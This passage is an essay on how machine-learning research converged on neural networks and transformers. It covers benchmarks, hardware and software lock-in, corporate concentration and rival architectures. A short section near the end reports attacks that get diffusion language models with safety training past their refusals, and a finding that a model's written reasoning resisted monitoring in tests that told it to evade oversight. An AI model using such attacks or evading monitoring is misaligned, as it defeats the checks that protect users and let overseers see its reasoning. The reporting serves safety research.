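Once one model family was clearly ahead, benchmarks gave researchers a reason to work on it. Suppose the best neural network classifies 90% of pictures correctly. One researcher raises this to 90.5%, while another improves a rival method from 75% to 85%. The second researcher has made the bigger advance, but only the first has a record to publish. Koch and Peterson point out that the safest career choice is to make small changes to the current leading model.

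Deep learning also let researchers set records unusually reliably by using larger networks and more data. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

Other standards lost influence as the scores rose. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted an award for earlier work on making support vector machines faster to train. In their speech, they compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun replied that preferring a worse method because it has a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His answer is reasonable when the difference in accuracy is large, but the standards he was prepared to relax had given people a reason to work on other model families.

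Researchers also came to rely on fewer datasets to test their models. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how often papers in 133 research areas used each available dataset. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which Lu and colleagues also used for keywords. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median across areas reached 0.60 in 2020. The trend was weaker in language research. Overall, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

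Many of these tests were designed for other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. When many areas borrow the same few datasets, a method that suits those datasets has an advantage in all of those areas.

Even so, benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. They twice helped an unfashionable method beat the one most researchers preferred, first in speech recognition and then in image recognition, with AlexNet. An outsider with a better score doesn't have to persuade anyone that the underlying theory is right, but the method must already work, and neural networks on the computers of 1995 often did not.

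### The hardware lottery

Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her account, the available hardware and software held neural networks back for decades before coming to favor them.

Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications. Ordinary processors work through instructions more or less in sequence. But no entry in the result depends on any other, so a GPU, which has many simple processing units, can work on a large number of entries at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with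 two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Other families gained less from GPUs and large datasets. A decision tree applies different tests to different cases, which makes it hard for a GPU to process many cases at the same time. The usual non-linear support vector machine compares training examples in pairs, and 1.3 million pictures make about 850 billion pairs. Rahimi and Recht found a faster approximation in 2007, but no other family improved with scale as reliably as neural networks.

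It was luck that the mass market for video games had already funded suitable chips. Specialised computers for AI had failed commercially in the 1980s and 1990s because too few people wanted them. But the ability to use cheap computation to improve accuracy is also a real strength of neural networks. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her history is stronger evidence that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded than that a better method lost.

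Since then, luck has mattered less and deliberate design more. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and a manufacturer recovers that investment only if customers use the chip for several years. Companies therefore design chips for models that already have commercial uses. Hooker suggests this may have held back capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Capsule networks may not have been better in the end, but researchers who wanted to find out needed more computing time for each experiment.

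*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to transformers, warning that chips optimised for them could hold back text diffusion, in which a model produces a passage by repeatedly refining a rough or noisy draft. This example is weaker because many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers and differ mainly in how they generate text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, in response to the general worry, that researchers can influence hardware too by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available. That may work for designs that manufacturers are already considering, but it is harder for a method that has no customers yet.

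### Software and skills

Software can favour one approach in the same way. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules, while neural network researchers usually had to use lower-level languages such as C++. Software now favours neural networks. As Fishman and Hancox-Li explain, modern machine-learning software is essentially a tool for backpropagation, so a researcher can build a new deep network in a few lines of code. A researcher whose method doesn't use backpropagation has to write much more from scratch, and will find fewer colleagues who can check the work or students who already know the method.

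*Convergence* (2026), an opinion essay, estimates that at any given time, two software frameworks have supported almost all research on such models. Each new user makes a framework more attractive to the next, because users share code, trained models and solutions to common problems.

These costs don't explain every neglected idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two ways of making artificial neurons more like biological ones. In the first, a neuron responds only when its inputs change. This would save energy, but it runs poorly on standard hardware and has never become popular. The second changes how a neuron combines its inputs. Researchers have mostly ignored it too, but it often requires changing only one line of code, so cost can't be the reason. Fishman and Hancox-Li think researchers ignore it because they care about what works and have little interest in whether it resembles the brain.

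The obstacles facing a new model family aren't permanent. Neural networks overcame unsuitable chips, unsuitable software and a shortage of trained people all at once. But they had the help of graphics chips, which the video game industry had paid to develop, and a future challenger can't count on similar help.

### The companies with the computers

As networks grew, owning large computers and large datasets became a bigger advantage. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, later hired Hinton, and bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its own laboratory. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent company) together spent at least $20 billion. Training the largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, cost an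 estimated one to two million dollars, more than most university groups could afford.

Companies have good reasons to prefer methods that make use of what they already own and that will improve their products soon. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether their research is in fact narrower. They sorted AI papers from a large preprint archive into several hundred topics and calculated diversity in several ways. One measure was

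*D* = Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of research on two different topics, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between those topics, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If research is split evenly between two topics at a distance of 1, *D* is 0.5. It falls to 0.18 if 90% of the research is on one topic, and to 0.1 if the split is even but the distance is only 0.2.

In samples of equal size, papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on subjects such as language, vision, online recommendations and computing infrastructure, and neglected health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. They also received about twice as many citations, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the papers' age and topics.

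The contrast between companies and universities is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, and the difference was often too small to distinguish from chance. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced what they study, but they may equally have chosen the same popular subjects independently. The study is descriptive, so it can't separate the two explanations.

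*Convergence* argues that money can't have caused the convergence on transformers, because transformers displaced other designs when OpenAI had only about 50 employees, well before the investment boom. This timing counts against speculative investment as the cause, but it doesn't rule out corporate resources, since Google was already one of the world's richest companies when its researchers introduced the transformer.

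### Transformers replace separate designs

AlexNet's success made neural networks dominant, but different fields still used different kinds. Vision researchers used convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture so they can recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. Language researchers mostly used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a memory as they go.

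A recurrent network makes poor use of a GPU because each step has to wait for the one before. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row. During training, a transformer layer can compare all one million pairs of tokens at once with a matrix multiplication. A GPU can finish this sooner than the 1,000 recurrent steps, even when it takes more arithmetic.

Researchers had also found that a network can learn a great deal about language by predicting words in ordinary text. They no longer needed people to label every example, so they could train on enormous amounts of text, and the transformer was well suited to using it.

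Transformers reached computer vision a few years later, when researchers began to treat patches of an image as tokens. By 2022, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li, transformers held the top five places on the main ImageNet leaderboard. They also led in object detection, speech recognition and most language tasks. In the sciences, *From inference to prediction* found that the use of convolutional networks levelled off and then fell after 2021 as transformers spread.

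Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this as a second wave of unification, after the one around 2015 that marginalized other model families. Vision researchers report that sharing a design lets them easily read papers on language, and an improvement in one area can quickly spread to others. These benefits also discourage researchers from choosing another design, because they would lose access to everyone else's improvements.

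*Convergence* describes how developers in many countries keep refining the transformer, for example by dividing it into specialised sub-networks, and how the improvements that work soon become standard everywhere. This research produces many new ideas, but most are adjustments to one model family.

### How concentrated research has become

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI topics rose strongly after 2012 and then stopped rising around 2017 on most of their measures. Some of their checks suggested a slight decline by 2020. The early rise is compatible with Koch and Peterson's finding that deep learning took off in 2013 while other methods stagnated, because the range of topics can grow while the range of methods shrinks. This happens, for example, when researchers apply one method to medical scans, translation and driving.

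The levelling-off may also be harmless. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on these results, acknowledges that concentration might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends.

The table shows how quickly a few subjects have grown, using more recent counts from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* of papers at the five conferences it covers. A paper can count towards both subjects. Diffusion models are deep networks that generate pictures and other data by gradually removing noise.

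| Year | All papers | Papers on language models | Papers on diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Fewer than 340 (under 4%) | About 128 (1%) |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | About 757 (6%) |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | About 2,101 (11%) |

These are keyword counts, so they only roughly indicate how many papers rely on transformers. The language-model count would leave out a paper that uses a transformer to track cars in a video, and it might include a paper about the social effects of chatbots that involves no work on model design. The true share of papers that use transformers is probably well above 19%, since transformers are now common in vision too. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of about 26,000 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, describes vision research as consolidating around large pretrained models and transformers, though work on older perception problems continues.

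Some subjects have shrunk in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. Papers on large language models more than doubled. The five topics that declined most all came from general machine learning. They included classical statistical inference and the training of deep networks, so even a subject within the dominant family could lose researchers to newer ones.

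## Whether the case for diversity holds for machine learning

A field can be right to converge on one approach, as chemists were with the oxygen theory of combustion, and machine learning may be right to converge on transformers. Philosophers of science usually count unification as a virtue. Fishman and Hancox-Li ask whether the reasons for wanting unified theories in physics and biology are also reasons for wanting a single machine-learning design.

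### Unified theories and unified models

Physicists expect a few laws to cover many phenomena because all matter consists of the same particles. The parallel argument for AI is that artificial neural networks work like brains, so one design should be able to do whatever a brain does. Fishman and Hancox-Li reply that the resemblance is weak. In 1998 Randall O'Reilly listed six minimum principles for a biologically inspired network, and the networks of the time met only two of them. By 2022 networks had hardly moved closer. Transformers came out of research on translation, with no biological model, and they displaced convolutional networks, which drew on studies of the visual cortex.

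A unified theory can also explain several laws that scientists previously had to accept separately, as the kinetic theory of gases does. A single architecture would explain AI's successes in this way only if it used the same mechanisms for different tasks. It might instead be a combination of many separate models, and then understanding how it translates would reveal nothing about how it recognises faces. In 2022 nobody could tell which description was more accurate.

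The last argument is that simpler theories are more likely to be true. But a general model is usually more complicated than each of the specialised models it replaces. Developers also select models for accurate prediction, so it is unclear what it would mean to call a transformer true.

These replies show that the analogy with physics fails, but most engineers don't rely on it. They use transformers because transformers work. Fishman and Hancox-Li agree that a shared tool has advantages, since it lets researchers in different fields work together without agreeing about much else.

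They weigh several risks against this benefit. Developers who expect one model to work everywhere are tempted to skip the specialists who know which data to trust and which outputs look wrong. Each decision to stay with neural networks makes the next one easier, because tools and skills accumulate around them. General models are harder to understand than models built on variables that people chose. General models also give more power to whoever controls them, and someone who receives arbitrary treatment from one may face the same treatment in many areas of life.

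The risk closest to the philosophical case for diversity is that scientists who borrow methods from machine learning will have only one that is good enough to use, and so no other method to check it against. Fishman and Hancox-Li add that an alternative has to be viable. It must be flexible enough for scientists' questions, fast enough to answer them in a reasonable time, and refined enough to give meaningful answers, which requires at least doing better than chance. They think a varied set of minimally viable methods is probably better for science than a single best one.

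This standard is too low for some purposes. Suppose the best method answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and two independent alternatives do so 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so a scientist who knows which method is best should not take a vote. Alternatives have to be nearly as good as the best method before they can correct it, but much weaker ones can still show a scientist which answers to recheck. In this example, the best method's answer is right 95% of the time when both alternatives agree with it, and 80% of the time when both disagree.

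### Which premises have changed

Researchers now know more about whether a general model uses shared mechanisms or is in effect many separate models. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. In the same year Clément Dumas and colleagues replaced part of a transformer's internal activity during one translation with activity from another, and could change the concept the model expressed without changing the output language. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) cites this work in its study of newer designs. Other research has found that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, so the degree of sharing probably varies from task to task. But the hope that one architecture would bring shared mechanisms looks better founded than it did in 2022.

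Switching to an unusual method has probably become easier in one respect, because AI systems can now write much of the software it needs. But they don't provide the computing power to train the resulting model, or colleagues with years of experience in the method.

Transformers have so far not crowded out every alternative in the sciences, as some feared they would. Medical researchers still rely heavily on logistic regression. The biggest change has been in the strength of what Fishman and Hancox-Li called the pragmatic argument, that researchers should pursue whatever works.

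### The case for convergence

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in human knowledge to get better results. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. In chess, one of his examples, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions outperformed attempts to capture how grandmasters think.

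If this is right, much of the diversity that machine learning lost was in ways of adding human knowledge, and the loss may not hurt the field. But Sutton's lesson favours methods that improve with computation, and the transformer is only one of them. Sutton has since become a critic of large language models, partly because they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

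Transformers also improve predictably. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the error *L* in predicting the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of adjustable connection strengths, or parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents are about 0.34 and 0.28. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with *N* times *D*. If developers split it optimally between a larger model and more text, ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the avoidable error.

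Taken alone, this diminishing return would favour dividing the money between designs, since a model with half the computing has only about 11% more avoidable error. But small differences in error can matter a lot in long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, reducing the chance of a mistake at each step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%. A developer with slightly better predictions may therefore have a much more useful product, which is a reason to concentrate the money on one design.

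A shared design also lets improvements spread quickly. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which gives the same result as standard attention while moving less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. It made training the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast. Anyone with a transformer could adopt it without changing the model.

Koch and Peterson see significant costs in AI's reliance on one approach, but they also point out that the field made its most dramatic progress after its researchers gave up much of their autonomy and let outsiders set narrow, measurable goals. They regard this as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to advance.

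The results are the strongest argument. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and those in its hardest tier can take a specialist days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model solved 6.3% of that tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because its makers corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). These changes explain very little of the rise, since the 2025 model would have scored only about 10% even if all its correct answers had been to problems without errors.

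### What success leaves unknown

GPT-6 Astra shows how much a huge investment in large neural networks can achieve, but not what the same investment in other methods would have achieved. It also does not show how much the architecture contributed. OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and much of that work might also have helped a different design.

Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that researchers can find out whether an alternative would be better only by investing similar time and energy in it. Comparisons between methods that have had unequal attention can be badly misleading. Their example is metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together. Papers had reported large gains over more than a decade, but when Kevin Musgrave and colleagues retested the methods in 2020 with the same network and equally careful tuning,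 most of the gains disappeared.

However, some methods lost out even though they were not neglected. Symbolic AI had most of the field's money and talent for about three decades. It and its rivals all worked with computers far slower than today's, and it still lost to statistical methods in speech recognition.

The success of current models changes what an alternative would have to offer. No rival can beat a score of 97.6% by much, so a new design would have to be cheaper, more reliable or easier to understand, or do well on tasks where current models are weak.

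### Comparisons between designs

Computer vision provides the best test of what happens when an older design gets the same care as a newer one, in an experiment that Fishman and Hancox-Li mention briefly. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that classified 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Training it with the methods then used for transformers raised this to 78.8%, with no change to the network. They next altered the design one step at a time, for example by using larger filters, until it reached 82.0%. Swin, a well-known transformer of similar size, scored 81.3%.

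Nearly half of the improvement came from better training alone, so earlier comparisons had credited the transformer architecture with gains that came from how it was trained. But Liu and colleagues also took several of their design changes from transformers, so the convolutional network caught up partly because researchers had a successful alternative to borrow from.

The result held up in larger models. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures, using up to 110,000 hours of processor time. The best one scored 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as transformers trained with comparable processor time.

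In language, the main alternatives change how a model remembers earlier text. Attention keeps a key and a value for every token. Linear attention drops the exponential from the attention formula, so the output for token *t* becomes a sum of the values *vⱼ*, each weighted by *qₜ·kⱼ*. The query is the same in every term, so the model can add up the products of keys and values in advance and store the total in a table *S*:

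*Sₜ* = *Sₜ*₋₁ + *kₜvₜ*ᵀ

The table *S* stays the same size however long the text is. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, *S* holds 16,384 numbers, whereas ordinary attention would store 25.6 million for a text of 100,000 tokens. A state-space layer also multiplies *Sₜ*₋₁ by a matrix *Aₜ*, which lets it discard earlier information. *Priming* (2026) therefore describes state-space models as a strict generalisation of linear attention.

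The saving has a drawback, as Waleffe and colleagues' phone-book test showed, so most recent designs keep some ordinary attention. The table below lists the comparisons that come closest to being fair. In each of the first four rows, the systems compared had similar budgets or the same training data.

| Alternative | Compared with | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernised convolutional network (2022) | Swin transformer | About 28 million parameters | 82.0% against 81.3% on ImageNet |
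| Convolutional network (2023) | Vision transformers | Up to 110,000 processor hours | 90.4% on ImageNet, about equal |
| State-space hybrid from Nvidia (2024) | Transformer | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 2.65 points better on average over 12 tasks |
| Kimi Linear, a linear-attention hybrid (2025) | The same model with full attention | 48 billion parameters, 3 billion in use at a time; 1.4 trillion tokens | 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning |
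| LLaDA, a diffusion language model (2025) | Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters; 2.3 trillion tokens against 15 trillion | 65.9 against 65.4 on MMLU |

Results from more recent hybrids support the same conclusion. In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as its earlier transformer with about half as many training tokens.

The Chinese company MiniMax had the opposite experience. In 2025 it released very large hybrids with seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, but later that year it returned to full attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said that hybrids had looked just as good on standard tests, but that larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. They also found the software for linear attention less mature. This is a reason for caution about the whole table, since a design can match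 transformers on small models and familiar tests and still fall behind at commercial scale.

Diffusion language models are fast because they can work on many tokens at once, while a standard chatbot writes one token after another. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote about 1,500 tokens per second in 2025. It slightly outscored the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on one programming test (30.9% against 28.5%) but did much worse on a set of hard science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). At the end of 2025, researchers at Ant Group extended the LLaDA approach to 100 billion parameters by converting a model already trained to write from left to right.

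All these rivals are deep networks. The strongest alternative to deep networks has been the tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, on data that come in tables, such as patient records or bank accounts. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 such datasets and found that tree ensembles still beat deep networks on tables of about 10,000 rows. By 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues had trained a transformer called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables, and it outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Tree ensembles remain viable and need little compute, but they no longer lead on some of the tables where they were clearly ahead.

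The evidence therefore shows only that attention throughout the network is not essential at moderate scale, and that a few designs close to the transformer match or beat it when given similar resources. Nobody has run a comparison with equal resources for methods less like the transformer, such as large Bayesian models of images.

### Whether hybrids add diversity

*Priming* describes a language model as a stack of layers, each with one part that moves information between tokens and another that processes the result. Attention and state-space layers are two options for the first part, and they "differ fundamentally" in how they store information from earlier tokens. A hybrid uses both and keeps the rest of the stack the same. It also usually learns from the same kind of text, by the same gradient descent, with the same goal of predicting the next token.

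Whether diversity helps depends on what could go wrong. If attention came to require too much compute for very long texts, researchers with experience of state-space layers could use those instead, so hybrid models, which combine the two, offer protection against that problem. They offer none if the limits of current models come from predicting text or from gradient descent itself. A diffusion model offers a little protection against the limits of predicting text, because it learns to fill in text in any order, but it still learns from text.

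Hybrids are weaker still as a check on transformers. The hybrids in *Priming*, like several others, start out as trained transformers. Conversion saves a great deal of computing, but the converted model probably keeps many of the original's mistakes along with its knowledge. A model trained on different data would be a more independent check, whatever its architecture.

### What a serious attempt costs

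Kitcher's result about critical mass may explain why companies don't test more distant alternatives at full scale. This is an inference, because Kitcher's model concerns researchers, not computing budgets. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a method achieves little without a training run of roughly that size, and a company can afford only one. With Kitcher's S-shaped curve and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, the company has a 0.60 chance of success if it spends its whole budget on the better method. Splitting the budget 80 to 20 lowers that chance to 0.57, and no split raises it above 0.60.

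Suppose there are five such companies. If one of them tried the second method, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, or to 0.72 if the methods succeed or fail independently. The industry could easily afford to try both methods, even though each company is right not to divide its own budget.

Kitcher's prize-seekers would solve this problem themselves. A company sharing the first method with four others would have a 0.12 chance of winning the prize, but a 0.30 chance if it switched to the second method and was the only one using it. Real companies have less reason to switch, because several can sell similar models at the same time instead of competing for a single prize. They may also think the alternatives have far less than a 0.30 chance of succeeding.

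The inference depends on small experiments being uninformative. If formulas like Hoffmann's hold for a new design, a developer can train a series of small models to estimate how a large one would perform. MiniMax's experience suggests that such estimates can miss important weaknesses, but they are much better than nothing, so a fair first test of a new design probably costs far less than a leading model.

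### What researchers think

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% doubted that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, who may have been more sceptical than people at the companies doing the scaling. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, in which systems learn by acting in a physical environment, 75% thought embodiment important for the future of the field. Only 31% of respondents chose to answer those questions, so the 75% mostly reflects the views of people who were already interested.

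Some of the reasons for doubt are already out of date. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the accompanying panel saw in current architectures, including poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments. OpenAI has also given it a way to keep notes during long programming jobs and to search earlier parts of its work. This solves part of the memory problem with a tool around the model, without a new architecture. The survey came before these developments, so its 76% figure is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

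Other calls for variety come from small groups. Gill (2023), in *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap*, summarises a discussion in which the philosopher David Danks pointed out that counts of published papers understate the dominance of neural networks, because companies leave much of their research unpublished. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said there was no pressure to innovate, but expected problems with neural networks to create it. Since then, developers have mostly responded to the problems by modifying neural networks rather than abandoning them. Rieck, in *The Monoculture of Machine Learning*, accepts that transformers deserve their popularity but considers it dangerous to depend on something researchers don't yet understand.

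Rieck's objection holds up better against recent progress than forecasts that transformers will stop improving. Such a forecast can turn out wrong within a year, but better scores don't make a model easier to understand.

### Whether safety findings carry over

Most research on how language models work, and on how to make them safe, has used transformers. If the findings apply only to transformers, developers who switched to a new design would know much less about their own systems, and that would be a serious argument for convergence.

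The tests so far are fairly encouraging for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three techniques from research on transformers to Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Most of the techniques worked on these designs. The first changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. The second reads the model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. The third recovers right answers from models that the researchers had trained to give wrong ones in certain situations.

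Other researchers found similar mechanisms. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau located where Mamba retrieves facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and altered individual facts with a method developed for transformers. Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a Mamba model with a transformer and found that most of the features they could identify in one had close counterparts in the other. Both models also had a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. But Mamba tended to store information about a token one position later than researchers used to transformers would expect, so they could miss it.

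These models had at most a few billion parameters, and the experiments concerned simple abilities such as recalling facts. Nobody has shown that methods for detecting deception in a large transformer would work on an equally capable model of another kind.

Defences against misuse seem to transfer less well. A chatbot that writes from left to right often avoids a harmful answer by starting with a refusal, which shapes the rest of the text. A diffusion model can fill gaps in any order. In 2025 Zichen Wen and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit this by supplying the text around the gaps, which led models with safety training to complete requests they would otherwise have refused. State-space layers have a different weakness. Alexandre Le Mercier and colleagues reported in 2026 that certain short phrases could make Mamba-based models lose information from earlier in a text. A large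 hybrid model was also vulnerable, but the pure transformers they tested were not.

Staying with one architecture doesn't guarantee that safety findings will last. Developers can often spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found this harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater control over what it writes and ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Developers already have to repeat such tests for every new model, so a change of architecture adds to existing work.

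## When researchers rely on the same AI systems

Machine learning's convergence on transformers can also make research in other fields more uniform. Researchers now use language models to generate hypotheses, write code and analyse data, and sometimes to run whole experiments. If most research groups rely on a few similar models, their work may become more alike.

### What scientists may fail to notice

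*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) examined what scientists hoped AI would do for them. Some wanted an "Oracle" to read the literature and suggest hypotheses, or a "Surrogate" to stand in for human participants and other sources of data. Others wanted a "Quant" to analyse data too complex for people, or an "Arbiter" to judge papers and grant applications.

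Scientists who rely on AI tools may develop a monoculture of knowing, in which they favour the questions and methods that suit AI. The tools work mainly by turning things into numbers, which makes results easy to compare but removes local detail. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers began to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

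A monoculture of knowers develops when scientists mistake one standpoint for a neutral one. For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model may believe the model can represent everyone, although its answers reflect its training data and its developers' choices.

Messeri and Crockett also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI helps them test. Suppose a disease has 100 plausible explanations, and researchers can test 40 of them by running AI on existing genetic data. They might test all 40 and publish more than ever, while forgetting the other 60.

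Shared tools can also spread hidden assumptions of the kind Longino worried about. The people who build a tool may make hundreds of judgements about its training data, and groups that adopt it later rarely know what those judgements were. Messeri and Crockett warned that science could narrow, but they did not measure whether it had.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a narrowing of focus in 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the papers.

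Scientists who used AI had more successful careers than those who didn't. They published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. The difference appeared in all six disciplines they studied and in more than 70% of the subfields. AI users concentrated on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference.

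Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without responding to each other. Researchers in such crowds lose some of the benefit of criticism even when they disagree.

Using the same AI systems can make papers more alike without making each one less original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI tend to be more novel and more highly cited, though this depends on how researchers use it. If 100 biologists each apply the same new model to a different protein that nobody has studied, every paper contains something new, but the 100 papers resemble one another.

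The 4.63% figure is a weak basis for claims about science as a whole. It compares papers that use AI with other papers, not science before and after AI, so the total range of topics shrinks only if scientists abandon other work to use AI. Papers that use AI also share technical vocabulary, which may make their subjects look more similar than they are. It is also unclear from the study whether AI caused the differences, although the career advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

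Most of the evidence also concerns older tools, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks. Results for the years since 2023 are similar but preliminary. A scientist who asks a chatbot for a hypothesis rarely mentions it in the abstract, so the study largely misses the kind of reliance that has grown fastest.

### A simulation of shared advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Sina Fazelpour, Joseph O'Brien and Hannah Rubin simulated a research community that consults one AI system. Each of its 100 teams makes 20 yes-or-no choices on an NK landscape, where the value of one choice depends on others. The AI can advise on ten of these choices. In drug research, those ten might include how to screen molecules by computer, and the other ten how to run an animal study or involve patients.

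In the main runs, a team has a 10% chance in each round of looking to its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it asks the AI or tries changing one of the ten choices it has the expertise to explore. It keeps a change only if its results improve, but the attempt uses up the round either way. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

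They first gave every team the same advice, which was to copy the AI-related choices of whichever team was then doing best. Whether this helped depended on how cleanly the problem divided into the part that AI could advise on and the part that it couldn't. They measured this with

*ρ* = *k*ᵢₙ / (*k*ᵢₙ + *k*ₒᵤₜ)

Here *k*ᵢₙ is the number of links between choices in the same part, including each choice's link to itself, and *k*ₒᵤₜ is the number of links to choices in the other part. Each choice has ten links in the main runs. If *ρ* is 1, all ten are within the same part, so teams can solve the two parts separately. When *ρ* is 0.6, an average of four go to the other part.

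When *ρ* was 0.8 or more, uniform advice usually improved the community's final results, especially if teams asked for it only sometimes. When *ρ* was 0.7 or less, the advice made little difference at best and did harm when teams asked often.

Uniform advice also reduced diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues counted the choices on which each pair of teams differed, then added up the average over the whole run. Diversity fell most on problems that divided cleanly, where the advice helped most. Losing diversity did not always hurt, because teams sometimes converged on better choices.

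When it did hurt, one of the two causes was premature agreement. Teams that copied the leader's choices improved quickly, but the whole community could then get stuck on the same local peak, as in Lazer and Friedman's networks.

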